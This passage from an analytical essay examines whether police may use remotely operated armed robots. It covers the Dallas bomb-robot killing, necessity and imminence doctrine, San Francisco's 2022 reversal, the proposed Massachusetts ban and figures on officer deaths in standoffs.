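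Enemark, following Heyns, divides necessity into three requirements: no milder force would work, the officer uses no more force than she needs, and the force is needed immediately. The last requirement is harder for a remote officer to meet because she never has to act in self-defense. Police have sometimes shot people who were reaching for a phone and explained afterward that they feared for their own safety. A remote officer can't give that explanation, and she can take time to see what is in the person's hand. She may still have to act quickly to protect someone else, and then she has to judge from a camera picture how serious the threat is. Enemark worries that she will sometimes judge badly, because she can't use all her senses or watch the person's manner up close as an officer in the room could.

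His discussion of proportionality is mostly about bystanders, since a bullet can pass through one person and hit another. A drone directly overhead would fire into the floor rather than across the room, which might protect people behind the target, though the bullet may ricochet if the floor is hard. He thinks a crowd around the target, like the presence of hostages, would make a remote shot harder to justify.

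Precaution is a reason both for and against using a drone. An officer who is safe has less reason to hurry, and she can use a loudspeaker to warn the person and give him time to stop. But a commander who sends only a drone rules out in advance the most common kind of police force, which is officers using their hands. The mildest options left are things like gas, electric shocks and rubber bullets. Enemark fears that police will use force "only as they can (rather than as they should)." Sending only a drone may commit them to more violence than the situation needs.

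This reasoning doesn't support a general rule that police may not kill remotely. Enemark thinks distance rules out self-defense as a justification but not the defense of others, though he is unsure whether a camera shows an officer enough to judge when that defense is necessary. His point about hands is also weaker for ground robots than for drones, because a robot with an arm can grip things. It is weaker still in a standoff with a rifleman, whom officers would not try to restrain by hand anyway.

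### A contained man, a sniper and a hostage-taker

Suppose a man with a rifle has shut himself in his house, alone. Police have moved the neighbors out, closed the street, and are watching the doors from behind armored vehicles. Nobody has heard a shot for three hours. As long as no officer has to approach, he is not about to kill anyone, except perhaps himself. Neither view lets police kill him. A police sniper who could see him through the window would have no right to fire, and neither would the operator of an armed robot.

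The two views seem to disagree when police send in a robot and the man aims his rifle at it. An officer standing in the doorway could shoot him, but it doesn't follow that the operator may. Calo's own rule of thumb could mislead here. In Stanford CIS's *The Legal and Ethical Ramifications of Letting Police Kill Suspects With Robots*, he says that if the Dallas officers could justifiably have thrown a grenade, they could probably send the bomb. This test works when the grenade would protect hostages, or officers who can't get away, but not when it would protect only the officer who throws it, because the operator isn't in that danger. Careful supporters of the one-more-weapon view should therefore agree that the operator may not fire.

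Waiting is expensive, since police have to keep the street closed and pay everyone at the scene. The ethicist Wendell Wallach warns in Mic's *Police Robots Could Save Black Lives and Blue Lives* that a city might one day blow up a hostage-taker because waiting him out would cost too much. Neither view justifies killing to save money. Waiting also gives police time to find a way to end the standoff without killing. Thomas Wanebo's *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment* (2018) describes a standoff with a man who lay with a rifle in a dip in an open field. In the seventh hour, police distracted him with loudspeakers and a low-flying helicopter while they drove a robot up behind him. The robot took the rifle with its claw, and he soon surrendered.

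If the man is firing from his window into a crowded street, keeping officers out of his reach doesn't protect the pedestrians, so both views allow police to kill him. Someone who accepts the property argument will ask whether the robot could use gas instead. But if the gas takes a minute to work, the gunman may kill somebody in that time, and the operator doesn't have to accept that risk on a pedestrian's behalf. Police should still clear the street. Once nobody is within range, the gunman is as contained as the man alone in his house, and police have to stop trying to kill him. If he has a long-range rifle in a city center, getting everyone out could take hours.

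The case for killing is just as clear when a man has shot one hostage, is holding a pistol to another's head and says he will fire in a minute. The threat to her is the same whether police are in the room or a mile away. Under both views, a robot may shoot him if the operator has a clear shot, but may not use a bomb that would kill the hostage too. A robot that tried to grab his arm would probably be too slow. Gas might not be safer for her either. The anesthetic that Russian forces pumped into a Moscow theater in 2002 to knock out hostages and hostage-takers killed more than a hundred of the hostages. But if the man is still talking and has threatened nobody for an hour, the threat isn't imminent, and police should keep him talking under either view.

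The views differ more on intermediate cases, such as a man who occasionally fires at an armored vehicle with officers inside. Many American judges would probably accept deadly force from a robot there, because he is shooting at officers and the law does not require police to use the least harmful option. Under the property argument, police should first move the vehicle back or send the robot in with gas, because they can try both without risking a life. The main disagreement is therefore over how much police must try before they kill, a question American courts have mostly avoided.

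### The reasonable officer who is not on the scene

Under *Graham v. Connor*, American judges assess police force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, but a robot's operator may be somewhere else. Enemark notes that on a strict reading, an officer who uses force from a distance could never claim to have acted reasonably. Judges are unlikely to go that far, because the phrase "on the scene" was meant to rule out hindsight. They could ask what a reasonable operator would have done with the same video and audio.

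Joh's objection is harder to answer. In Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*, she asks what the rules on force mean when police are "far away from a suspect posing a threat." Judges defer to officers, she explains, partly because people make mistakes under stress and partly because officers may fear for their lives. Judges have often accepted an officer's statement that he was afraid, even when the fear turned out to be mistaken. Joh suggests that robots, which feel no fear, might deserve less latitude. The operator of a remote-operated robot may be angry or frightened for a colleague, but she isn't afraid that the suspect will shoot her, so judges have less reason to forgive a mistake.

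A second problem is that the operator may know less than an officer in the room. Jonathan Turley (2016), a law professor who thought using the Dallas robot made sense, doubted whether a robot's camera gives police the same view of the situation as an officer there would have. *Tennessee v. Garner* requires probable cause to believe that a suspect poses a serious threat, so an operator who can't see enough to have probable cause can't lawfully kill the suspect.

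Wanebo thinks the old rules rest on two assumptions, that officers decide in a split second and that they are close to their target with a clear line of sight. He finds a precedent for changing the rules in *Garner* itself. For centuries the common law let officers kill a fleeing felon as a last resort. That was easier to defend when police carried no guns, because an officer could kill only someone within arm's reach, who could also hurt the officer. Guns let police kill people who were running away and no longer threatened them, and a century later the Supreme Court changed the rule. Wanebo argues that the rules should change again because robots can kill around a corner while officers stay out of sight.

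He would keep *Graham* but have judges examine a killing more strictly whenever police had time to think. Judges would ask how long police had to decide, whether the situation was changing or static, and whether practical less-lethal options existed and officers considered them. They would also ask whether the person posed an imminent threat or was only in a position to pose one. *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), decided after he wrote, requires judges to consider the whole encounter, which addresses part of his complaint. But judges still don't have to fault police for passing over a less forceful option.

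The Supreme Court's main reason, given in *United States v. Sharpe* (1985), was its worry that a creative judge can nearly always imagine some other way for police to have achieved their aim. That worry is fair when an officer meets a man with a knife in an alley, but much weaker when the officers themselves spent hours listing the alternatives. Wanebo imagines an officer aiming a beanbag shotgun at a man who charges her with a baseball bat. If the shotgun would stop him and she drops it to shoot him with her pistol, a judge who asks only whether deadly force was reasonable will miss what she did wrong. The same is true of an operator who has time to load either gas or explosives and chooses the explosives.

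### Can an operator plead uncertainty?

Page examines what she calls uncertain threats, in which someone makes a movement that could mean he is about to draw a gun, but no gun is visible. American police trainers teach that waiting to see the weapon may be fatal, because an attacker can fire before even a trained officer reacts. Page agrees that this danger is real, but she thinks it justifies a general permission to shoot only during a known violent crime, not when people are calm or even when they struggle with officers during an arrest.

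In her main example, police arrive at a bank knowing that the robber has shot a teller. They order him to freeze, and his hands move toward his waistband. She gives three reasons for letting officers shoot. His earlier violence makes it more likely that he is reaching for a gun. He has also lost his claim to be treated the same as innocent people when police decide who should bear a risk. And if he could kill many customers, shooting him may be the lesser evil even though he might be unarmed.

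Page does not discuss robots, but using one would change her example. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the robber is reaching for a gun, and that if he is, waiting to see it gives him a one-in-three chance of killing the officer. Waiting then carries a 20% risk that the officer dies, while shooting at once carries a 40% risk of killing a man who wasn't reaching for a gun. The officer may be right to shoot anyway, because the robber has just shot a teller. If a robot takes the officer's place and nobody else is in range, the 20% risk falls to zero while the 40% risk stays the same, so shooting protects only the robot. If a customer is standing next to the robot and the robber is as likely to kill her, the 20% risk returns, and so does the justification for shooting.

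The fairness argument changes in the same way. Page thinks the robber should bear more of the risk than an officer or a customer, which makes sense when one of them has to bear it. If he can shoot only the robot, there is no risk to divide among them. His earlier crime doesn't justify killing him now, because that would be punishment, and Page insists that police may not punish.

An operator loses the excuse of uncertainty when only the robot is in danger. She may know less than an officer in the room would, because a camera shows less, but she can find out more by waiting. An officer's excuse rests on both his uncertainty and the risk that finding out would get him killed. The operator keeps the excuse only to the extent that delay would endanger other people, so a hostage's position in the room matters more than anything about the operator.

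Page's second example shows how much good this could do. A man outside a shop is listening to loud music through headphones under his winter hat. When two officers start talking to him, he reaches into his pocket for his phone to turn the music down. He can't hear them yell at him to freeze, and when he quickly pulls his hand out, one of them shoots him. An operator talking to him through a robot would have had no reason to fire before the phone came out. Page would accept a policy of shooting in such cases only if governments showed that it saved lives overall and if police valued civilians' lives at least as highly as officers' lives. A policy of shooting people to protect robots could not meet these conditions.

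Operators might need different training to take advantage of their safety. Page recounts that when Richard Haste, a New York officer who killed an unarmed teenager in 2012, was slow to shoot in the police academy's simulator, a sergeant would yell, "You're dead now!" An operator trained that way could still shoot quickly when controlling a robot, even though waiting would not put the operator's life at risk.

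### When containment may fail

Police would answer that it is rare for no officer to be in danger. A robot can replace the officer who would have gone in, but other officers still have to guard the doors, and an armed man may come out. After the Dallas attack, a writer for Police1 asked whether the law requires officers to endanger themselves unnecessarily before using deadly force. It doesn't, and Stanford CIS's *'Bomb Robot' Takes Down Dallas Gunman, but Raises Enforcement Questions* quotes Calo saying officers have no such duty when someone remains "an ongoing lethal danger." Still, officers who don't have to walk into danger may be able to step back from it, and a robot sometimes makes that possible.

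The strength of the reply depends on what "imminent" means. Page quotes a handbook by two career FBI agents, Urey Patrick and John Hall, who say it means that "the danger could happen at any moment." On that definition, every armed man within range of police is an imminent threat for as long as the standoff lasts. Police could kill him in the first hour or the tenth, even if he did nothing in between. They could kill most people who barricade themselves with a gun, which is far more killing than either view of robots should accept. Heyns's "seconds, not hours" and Wanebo's question about who is merely in a position to attack are meant to exclude such killings. The drawback of the stricter meaning is that an officer may die in the second between the start of an attack and the response.

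A sensible compromise depends on whether police can contain the man without leaving anyone where he can harm them. If barriers, distance and a robot with a camera are enough, police should use them and wait. If officers must stay where he can shoot them because someone else would otherwise die, the threat to those officers counts just as a threat to a hostage would.

This question is difficult in the Dallas case. Wanebo writes that Johnson was trapped because police held both of his exits. But he had cover behind a brick corner, and officers could reach him only by opening a door within a few feet of him or crossing about 30 feet of bare hallway. Police bullets hit the corner many times without killing him. Brown, the police chief, said he feared that Johnson would charge "at a split second" and kill many more officers before they could stop him. Wanebo reports that talks broke down, that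 another exchange of fire followed, and that Johnson told police the end was coming. He also writes that Johnson fired at the robot as it approached, though WFAA's account mentions no such shots. If he did, the damage to the robot doesn't matter, but the shots would show that he was still willing to fire.

People who see the robot as one more weapon can defend the bomb because officers, and perhaps students, were in danger. The property argument doesn't automatically rule it out, since Johnson could always have shot people as well as the robot. But under that argument, police must still explain why they could not protect those people in some other way. They had some time to consider alternatives, because roughly 45 minutes passed between the proposal of the bomb and the explosion. Their best explanation is that pulling back would have made it harder to contain a man with a rifle in a building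 where dozens of people were hiding. They also expected that gas would make him come out shooting.

Wanebo concludes that the killing was reckless but reasonable, and therefore constitutional. This seems right as a reading of American law, but the answer is less certain under the stricter international principles. If officers could safely have held Johnson from farther away, with everyone else out of rifle range, they would have had no right to send the bomb, even though he would have been just as well armed and eager to kill.

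## The case for banning weapons on police robots

A person can believe that the Dallas police were right to kill Micah Johnson and still want a law against armed police robots. They killed him in an emergency, when he had just shot five officers dead. A law would also govern every later decision, including those about less dangerous suspects by less careful police, and the groups that want a ban expect many of those decisions to go badly.

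In a 2022 commentary on the news site Common Dreams, the ACLU grants that anyone can think up a case in which a killer robot sounds reasonable. But it calls such cases "movie-plot scenarios" and says they are a small share of police violence, much of which is unjustified.

Suppose, for illustration, that over ten years a state's police face five standoffs like the one in Dallas, and that in each of them an armed robot lowers the chance of an officer's death by 20 percentage points. Allowing the robot then saves about one officer. Suppose the police also use it in other standoffs, where half the suspects would have surrendered if officers had waited. Two such uses would kill about one person who would have surrendered, which cancels the benefit if every life counts the same. If a gunman's life counts for less, it takes a few more uses. The case for a ban therefore depends mostly on how many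 extra uses there would be, which nobody knows. Supporters of the robot think a strict rule would keep the number near zero, but supporters of a ban doubt that police would follow the rule or that anyone would enforce it.

### How rare uses become common

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls it mission creep when police acquire equipment for extreme circumstances and end up using it in ordinary ones. Its examples are Predator drones, built for the military, flying over protests, and a police drone hovering at an activist's window. The ACLU notes that manufacturers promote robot dogs mainly for scouting in hostage and barricade incidents, but police in Honolulu used theirs to look over homeless encampments.

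All of these machines were used to watch people. The history of SWAT teams is better evidence because it involves force. American police created the teams for snipers, hostage-takers and similar emergencies. In *War Comes Home*, a 2014 study of more than 800 SWAT deployments, the ACLU found that only 7% were for a hostage, barricade or active-shooter incident. In 79%, the team was searching a home with a warrant, usually for drugs. The study covered only agencies that answered the ACLU's records requests, so the national figures may differ, but they would have to differ greatly for emergencies to make up most deployments.

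Armed robots could spread in a similar way without anyone acting in bad faith. A commander who leaves an armed robot in the van and then loses an officer will have to explain that choice. Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk adds to the pressure. Under it, commanders should send the machine whenever other things are equal, and the commander who judges whether they are equal is also the one who would have to face a dead officer's family. The ACLU goes further and says that risk-free force will inevitably be overused. That claim depends partly on whether an operator at a screen kills more readily, which needs its own evidence, but the commander's incentive exists either way.

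The comparison with SWAT teams is limited. Police may send a SWAT team on an ordinary drug search because the search is lawful, but every killing needs its own legal grounds, whether or not police use a robot. Judges apply the law on deadly force loosely, though, and rarely ask whether police could have waited.

Opponents also fear that armed robots would make policing more military even if they never fired. The ACLU notes that Ghost Robotics has already built a robot dog that carries a rifle, for sale to armies. Some departments have used military-style equipment simply to intimidate people, which the ACLU says discourages dissent. A department that kept an armed robot for emergencies could also use it to intimidate people at a demonstration.

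### Race, poverty and weak oversight

The ACLU's commentary cites figures to explain its distrust of police. Police in the United States kill around a thousand people a year, and Black people are three times as likely as white people to be killed. Since 2013, fewer than 2% of police shootings have led to criminal charges against the officer.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of those shootings were lawful. The first covers all police killings, almost none of which involved a robot. Robots might narrow the gap, since an operator in no danger has less reason to shoot a man reaching for his phone. But police would probably use armed robots most where they already use the most force, and the early uses of unarmed ones have not reassured people. When New York police took a robot dog on an operation in the Bronx in 2021, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez objected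 that they were testing it on "low-income communities of color." Human Rights Watch cited her criticism when it urged other cities to copy a New York proposal to keep weapons off police robots.

The most carefully worked-out plan comes from the Policing Project, a research center at New York University School of Law. It proposes a moratorium, a ban that lasts until lawmakers decide otherwise, with three terms. Police could not:

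- equip a robot with a weapon to be used against a person;
- use a robot, or anything attached to it, in a way reasonably likely to cause death or injury;
- use a robot to physically threaten a person.

The center's first reason is that policing has deep structural problems, including poor oversight and rules that shield officers from liability, which make robotic force too risky for now. Its second is that researchers know too little about how such robots affect people and their rights. The center suggests that a task force could study the machines on the market, set standards for safety and accountability, and learn the views of communities where police would be most likely to use the robots. The task force could also propose legal changes, such as ending immunity from lawsuits for reckless or negligent harm. The center wants the task force to include civil society groups and community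 advocates.

The first reason, that oversight is too weak for armed robots, applies equally to pistols, which kill far more people. The best reason to single out robots is practical. No American legislature will take away officers' guns, but legislatures can refuse a new weapon before departments have bought it, trained with it and come to depend on it. The center also warns people who like the technology that if a department arms a robot without rules and something goes wrong, police could lose their unarmed robots in the backlash, including those they use for search and rescue.

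A harder problem is that the moratorium covers less-lethal force. The center acknowledges that a robot with a less-lethal weapon might end an incident that would otherwise end in a shooting. Under the moratorium, Albuquerque police could not have used their robot to send gas into the motel room, and the alternatives might have been worse for the man inside. EFF and the ACLU also want to ban less-lethal weapons on robots, and the ACLU would forbid a robot even to nudge someone. They fear that police would use gas and electric shocks more often because it would be easy, and that some of those uses would kill. They may be right, but their case is weaker than the one against bombs and guns, because people usually survive a needless use of gas, and gas sometimes lets police avoid killing someone.

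### San Francisco and Oakland

In 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted to allow lethal police robots, then voted against them a week later. The subject came up because of a 2021 state law, AB 481, which requires police to list certain military-style equipment and get their local elected body's approval for a written policy on its use. The ACLU says San Franciscans learned about their department's robots only because of this law.

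According to Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022), the draft policy allowed deadly force by robot when the risk of loss of life to the public or officers "is imminent and outweighs any other force option available." A risk can't outweigh an option, so the wording presumably meant that no other kind of force would deal with the threat.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors tightened the ordinance on November 29, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2022). The supervisors first rejected changes proposed by Hillary Ronen, 6 to 5, then voted 9 to 2 for a new test from Aaron Peskin. Officers could use a robot to kill if other force and de-escalation had failed, or if they had evaluated those alternatives and concluded that neither would work. The supervisors also voted unanimously to leave the decision to the three senior officials. The ordinance then passed 8 to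 3, with Ronen, Dean Preston and Shamann Walton against.

This rule was stricter than the one American courts impose, but it would probably have allowed the Dallas bomb. Officers there had considered and rejected gas and several other plans, and their chief approved the killing. People who thought the killing was justified might think this shows the rule was sensible, but opponents took it to mean that officers could satisfy the rule by considering alternatives and dismissing them.

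The three dissenters joined dozens of demonstrators outside City Hall on December 5, the Associated Press reported in *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). The board met again the next day. The Associated Press described the reversal as unanimous, but San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD's killer robots are off the table for now* quotes Matthew Guariglia, who works on police surveillance at EFF, describing it as an 8-to-3 vote.

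Both are right, because there were several votes. The minutes of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors for December 6 give the order:

1. Peskin moved to delete the changes of the week before, and won by 6 to 5. The supervisors then unanimously rescinded that vote.
2. He moved to delete them and add the sentence "robots will not be used as a deadly force option." This passed by 8 to 3.
3. The supervisors unanimously passed the whole ordinance on police equipment, which now included the ban.
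4. They unanimously sent a separate copy of the robot policy back to a committee, so that they could reconsider it later.

The ban itself passed 8 to 3, and the unanimous vote was for the larger ordinance. Five supervisors had changed sides: Peskin, Connie Chan, Gordon Mar, Myrna Melgar and Ahsha Safaí. The three who voted against the ban, Matt Dorsey, Rafael Mandelman and Catherine Stefani, had voted to allow lethal robots the week before.

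Some officials complained that nothing substantive had changed in a week, which was true of the robots. Preston replied that the public had not had enough time to speak. Mar said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). His concern is close to the main argument for a ban, because it is about how other police forces would use the permission rather than whether San Francisco's would abuse it.

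The ban is narrower than EFF and the ACLU would like. San Francisco police may still send robots to scout dangerous places and remove bombs, and the sentence the supervisors added covers only deadly force. Guariglia still thought the ban was important, because anyone who wants lethal robots in the city now has to overturn it.

Oakland police had wanted to arm robots with shotguns that autumn, but settled for pepper spray after public opposition, the Associated Press reported. The Policing Project's moratorium would rule out that compromise. Oakland and San Francisco were the only two cities to have discussed lethal robots under AB 481 by then, according to the Associated Press. In both, police asked for the weapon and lost once the public heard about it, which suggests that requiring police to ask permission in public can be a strong restraint even without a ban.

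### Where the law stands

Few American police forces are under any specific rule about armed robots. Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that lawmakers and residents are realizing that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. That is slightly too strong, because North Dakota has barred police from putting lethal weapons on drones since 2015, though it left them free to use less-lethal ones. But it is true of most of the country, including California outside San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a statewide bill on armed robots, AB 2681, in 2024, and another, SB 93, also failed.

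Massachusetts has come closest to a statewide ban. The House passed H.5444 by 155 to 1 on May 20, 2026, according to House Speaker Ron Mariano's statement *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). The bill, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts House of Representatives, 2026), would make it a crime for anyone to make, sell, own or operate a robot with a weapon on it. It counts drones as robots, and irritants and rubber bullets as weapons. A first offense would carry at least 18 months' imprisonment. The military would be exempt, and defense contractors would be partly exempt.

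Police could use an armed robot for only three purposes:

- to destroy or defuse explosives;
- to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury;
- to test the equipment or train for those uses.

The Athol Daily News (2026) reported that police could still use armed robots for "imminent threats," though the exception is much narrower than that sounds. Police facing such a threat could use a robot to blow open a door, but not to aim the charge at the gunman behind it. In practice, these uses could be hard to separate. San Francisco police wanted the option of using explosive charges both to break into buildings and to incapacitate or disorient a dangerous person. A charge meant only to breach a thin wall may kill someone leaning against the other side. A court would then have to decide whether police had destroyed property or attacked a person.

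The Massachusetts bill would also prevent some gentler ways to end a standoff. Because the bill counts gas as a weapon, police could not send in a robot to release it, as Albuquerque police did. They also could not use a robot to hold a gunman until officers arrived, because the bill forbids anyone, including police, from physically restraining a person with a robot.

The bill does address the complaint about weak oversight. Police would need a warrant to send an armed robot onto private property wherever an officer would need one to enter. They would have to file quarterly reports giving the target and reason for each use, and the state would publish the reports once a year. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue.

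The bill had to pass the Senate before the formal session ended on July 31. The law firm Mintz (2026) described two routes, a vote on the bill alone or a place in a larger package. Senators took the second, adding the robot ban to an economic package that passed on July 23, according to state senator Will Brownsberger's summary, *Economic Development Bill* (2026). The summary mentions police use of armed robots only against bombs and with a warrant, so the Senate's exception may be narrower than the House's.

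The House had already passed its own version of the economic package, and Comerford, another state senator, expected the two chambers to appoint a committee to settle the differences. The chambers had not agreed on several key bills when the session ended, but Progressive Mass' *What Happened on the Last Day of the Formal Legislative Session?* (2026) notes that they had changed their rules to make it easier to finish such bills later. On December 1, the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026) reported that neither chamber had held a recorded vote the week before, and it still described bills that had gone to such committees. The robot ban does not appear to have become law by then. Both chambers have voted for some form of it, so the wider fight over the package is probably a bigger obstacle than opposition to the ban.

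Other proposals differ a good deal in what they would let police do.

In New York City, Councilmember Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced a bill on April 30, 2026, to stop police from arming robots or using them in ways likely to injure people. Hoodline's *City Council Rushes To Keep NYPD Robo Cops Unarmed* (2026) reports that it would turn an internal police policy into law. The bill excludes drones, so department policy would still govern armed drones. Human Rights Watch praised a proposal with much the same aim in 2021, but five years later the city had not passed such a law. A state Senate bill, S 3049, would also cover surveillance robots. It was in committee in January 2026, according to LegiList's *S 3049*. Another New York bill would ban armed robots for civilians but exempt police, and Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* contrasts it with a Montana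 proposal that included local police.

In October 2026, Atlanta councilmember Liliana Bakhtiari proposed a measure that would stop police from acquiring AI tools that can use lethal force without human oversight, as Abusaid (2026) reports in *'Robots with guns'*. It is called the H.A.L.T. Act, for Human Authority over Lethal Technology, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026). The measure addresses autonomous weapons, so a robot like the one in Dallas, with an officer at the controls, would remain legal.

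In 2026, Senator Jim Justice of West Virginia introduced a federal bill that would move in the opposite direction. It would create a pilot program, under the Federal Aviation Administration, for police drones with non-lethal devices. Police would use them in incidents such as active shootings and hostage-takings. Justice argues that the drones would protect officers without deadly force. Police could try out a drone with an electric shock weapon on a hostage-taker, whereas the Massachusetts bill would criminalize the same drone.

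### What manufacturers have promised

For now, most limits come from police departments and the companies that make the robots. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, forbids customers to arm it. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Skydio, a drone maker, and Clearpath Robotics had similar rules.

In October 2022, six robot makers (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath, Open Robotics and Unitree) jointly pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose mobile robots or support others in doing so, and to review customers' plans where possible. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. The pledge would not have prevented the Dallas killing. Remotec, which made that robot, did not sign it, and bomb-disposal robots are among the existing police technologies the signatories did not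 object to.

Companies can also change their minds. In June 2026, EFF drew attention to a podcast in which Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said it had been "misguided" to write policies against uses that seem bad from an office in Silicon Valley. The interviewer had asked about armies, not police, but Skydio supplies many American police departments, and EFF took his answer to mean that the company would not limit what its customers do. Five years earlier, Human Rights Watch had cited Skydio as one example of a company with good contract terms, but argued that such terms were only a start and that governments needed to pass laws.

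Some manufacturers agree that promises are not enough. Boston Dynamics supports the Massachusetts bill, as do MassRobotics, an industry group, and the ACLU of Massachusetts. The manufacturers' interest is partly commercial. Robert Playter, Boston Dynamics' chief executive in 2021, said robots would succeed in the long run only if people did not worry about being harmed by them. A law would also bind competitors that never made a promise.

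### Has the use of armed robots spread?

The prediction that police would routinely kill with robots has not come true so far in the United States. The Policing Project states that American police have not killed anyone by robot since Dallas. Its statement is undated, but EFF also mentioned no second killing in a June 2026 article arguing that armed machines are on the way. The groups with the strongest motive to publicize one would probably have found it. American police kill around a thousand people a year, so the Dallas killing is about one in ten thousand over the decade.

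Supporters of a ban can argue that public anger stopped San Francisco and Oakland from arming robots and may have discouraged police elsewhere from asking to do so. They can also argue that the spread has taken another form, through drones and less-lethal weapons. Police drones have multiplied quickly in California, and CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) describes angry local hearings about them. EFF reports that the company Campus Guardian Angel planned to test drones in Georgia and Florida schools in the fall of 2026. These drones crash into an attacker or spray irritants. A few years earlier, a backlash had led Axon, which makes Tasers, to pause work on a drone with a shock weapon, also meant to stop school attackers.

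EFF objects that the school drones are unproven and that a gunman who fires at one may hit people running away behind it. Those are reasonable worries about a bad product, but they are weaker evidence for the claim that permission to kill in emergencies leads to killing in ordinary cases, since nobody has yet used these drones to kill. The main evidence for that claim is still the history of SWAT teams.

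Haiti is a counterexample to the restrained American record. Since March 2025, Haitian government forces, with help from private contractors, have used explosive drones against the gangs that control most of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Human Rights Watch counted more than 1,200 deaths from the strikes by late January 2026. At least 60 of the dead, including 17 children, reportedly had no connection with the gangs. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said in October 2025 that most of the strikes were probably unlawful under human rights law.

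The case for Haiti's drone strikes is much like the case for the Dallas robot. Haitian police face men with better weapons, officers who went into gang territory on foot would often die, and a person steers each drone. Within a year, the Haitian government was using the method hundreds of times as often as American police had in ten years.

But a standoff is very different from the Haitian strikes. Police in a standoff have surrounded one person and can usually talk to him, clear the neighbors out and wait. The Haitian forces attack people they have not surrounded and have little prospect of arresting, in crowded neighborhoods that the state does not control, often when nobody is shooting. The strikes are closer to a military campaign than to police work, although Türk judged them by the stricter rules that apply to police.

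Haiti also had no sitting parliament when the strikes began, and its courts barely functioned. American oversight is weak in the ways the Policing Project describes, but San Francisco's city council stopped the police there within a week. Haiti does show that a government that feels desperate enough can go from having no armed drones to mass killing in months, leaving opponents little time to organize. That is a reason to write the limits before an emergency, while the people who would have to follow them are still calm enough to agree.

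## How much danger a robot takes away from officers

The case for banning armed police robots depends partly on how much the weapons protect officers. In most standoffs they probably add very little protection, because few officers die in standoffs and sending in an unarmed robot first already removes some of the danger. A weapon could matter much more in the rare standoff where the gunman is likely to kill someone soon and police can't get people out of his way.

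### Where officers die

Attackers killed 53 American officers in 2025, the lowest number since 2020, and 43 of them died by gunfire, according to the FBI's *Officers Killed and Assaulted in the Line of Duty, 2025* (2026). Two of the 53 died in what the FBI calls tactical situations, which include standoffs. Twenty died while responding to a crime or to something suspicious, six while serving warrants, five in traffic stops and five in ambushes. Few of these attacks probably left time to bring in a robot.

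The share was higher in 2024. The FBI's *Officers Killed and Assaulted in the Line of Duty, 2024 Special Report* lists 7 of 64 deaths under tactical situations and gives no circumstances for another seven. Older figures are harder to compare. FBI numbers for 2019, reprinted by the local news site AllOnGeorgia, list 9 of 48 deaths under tactical situations, but the category then included searches and arrests with a warrant, and only three of the nine officers died in barricade or hostage incidents.

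The best source for a longer period is *A Descriptive Analysis of Occupational Fatalities Due to Felonious Assault* (2017), in which three Mayo Clinic doctors, Thompson, Hartman and Sztajnkrycer, reviewed FBI records of 1,012 officers killed by attackers between 1996 and 2014. Of these, 57 (5.6%) died in tactical operations, which include drug and fugitive task force work as well as SWAT operations. Nearly two thirds of the 57 were serving high-risk warrants. About ten died at barricades and four in hostage rescues, together less than one death a year.

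Even these deaths are not all ones that a robot could have prevented. In Dallas, Johnson killed all five officers before police cornered him.

Many more officers are hurt than killed. Police agencies reported 90,178 assaults on officers in 2025, or 13.8 for every 100 officers. The attacker used only hands, fists or feet in about three quarters of them, and a gun in fewer than 4%. Assaults with guns injured 445 officers, down from 517 in 2023. The Fraternal Order of Police, a large police union, had counted 292 officers shot in 2026 by November 30, with 31 killed, according to Law Officer's *FOP Reports 292 Officers Shot in 2026* (2026). Neither set of injury figures shows how many of these officers were at a standoff.

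Based on recent numbers, a robot that prevented every officer's death in a standoff would save perhaps two to seven officers a year, out of about 750,000 in the country. Those lives are worth saving, but if the robot saved them by killing the suspect, the number of additional suspects killed would depend on how many standoffs police used it in and how those standoffs would otherwise have ended.

### How standoffs end

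The most detailed outcome figures come from a survey that David Klinger, the criminologist who defended the Dallas robot, carried out with a colleague. Klinger and Rojek (2008), in *A Multi-Method Study of Special Weapons and Tactics Teams*, asked American police agencies with at least 50 officers what their SWAT teams had done between 1986 and 1998. The agencies that answered reported 1,180 hostage incidents and 8,284 call-outs to barricades, meaning cases in which someone had shut himself in and would not come out. (The summary of the same study gives 7,384 barricades, so one of the two figures is probably a typing error.)

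Suspects in these operations were more dangerous to themselves than police were to them. Klinger and Rojek confirmed that SWAT officers fatally wounded 139 people and that 379 people killed themselves. After adjusting for missing reports, they estimated 241 deaths from police gunfire and 449 suicides. Those totals cover every kind of SWAT operation, including drug raids. But about 65% of the shootings happened at barricades or hostage incidents, and so did the vast majority of the suicides. Dividing by roughly 9,500 barricade and hostage call-outs gives a rough outcome for each suspect:

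- about 5% killed themselves;
- about 2% died from police gunfire;
- the other 93% or so survived.

The two death rates are probably too high, because the agencies kept less complete records of call-outs than of deaths. The survey does not separate survivors who surrendered from those whom officers overpowered or those who recovered from gunshot wounds. Some of the people police shot seem to have wanted to die. Where teams reported on motive, they classified 51 of 216 shootings as attempts to provoke police into firing.

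SWAT officers often did not shoot even when the suspect did. Agencies reported 455 operations in which a suspect fired a gun and no SWAT officer did, compared with an estimated 342 in which officers fired at people. In some of the 455, suspects were shooting at their own furniture or at officers safe inside armored vehicles, but in others officers held their fire while bullets came toward them. Police with good cover can often wait, even without a robot.

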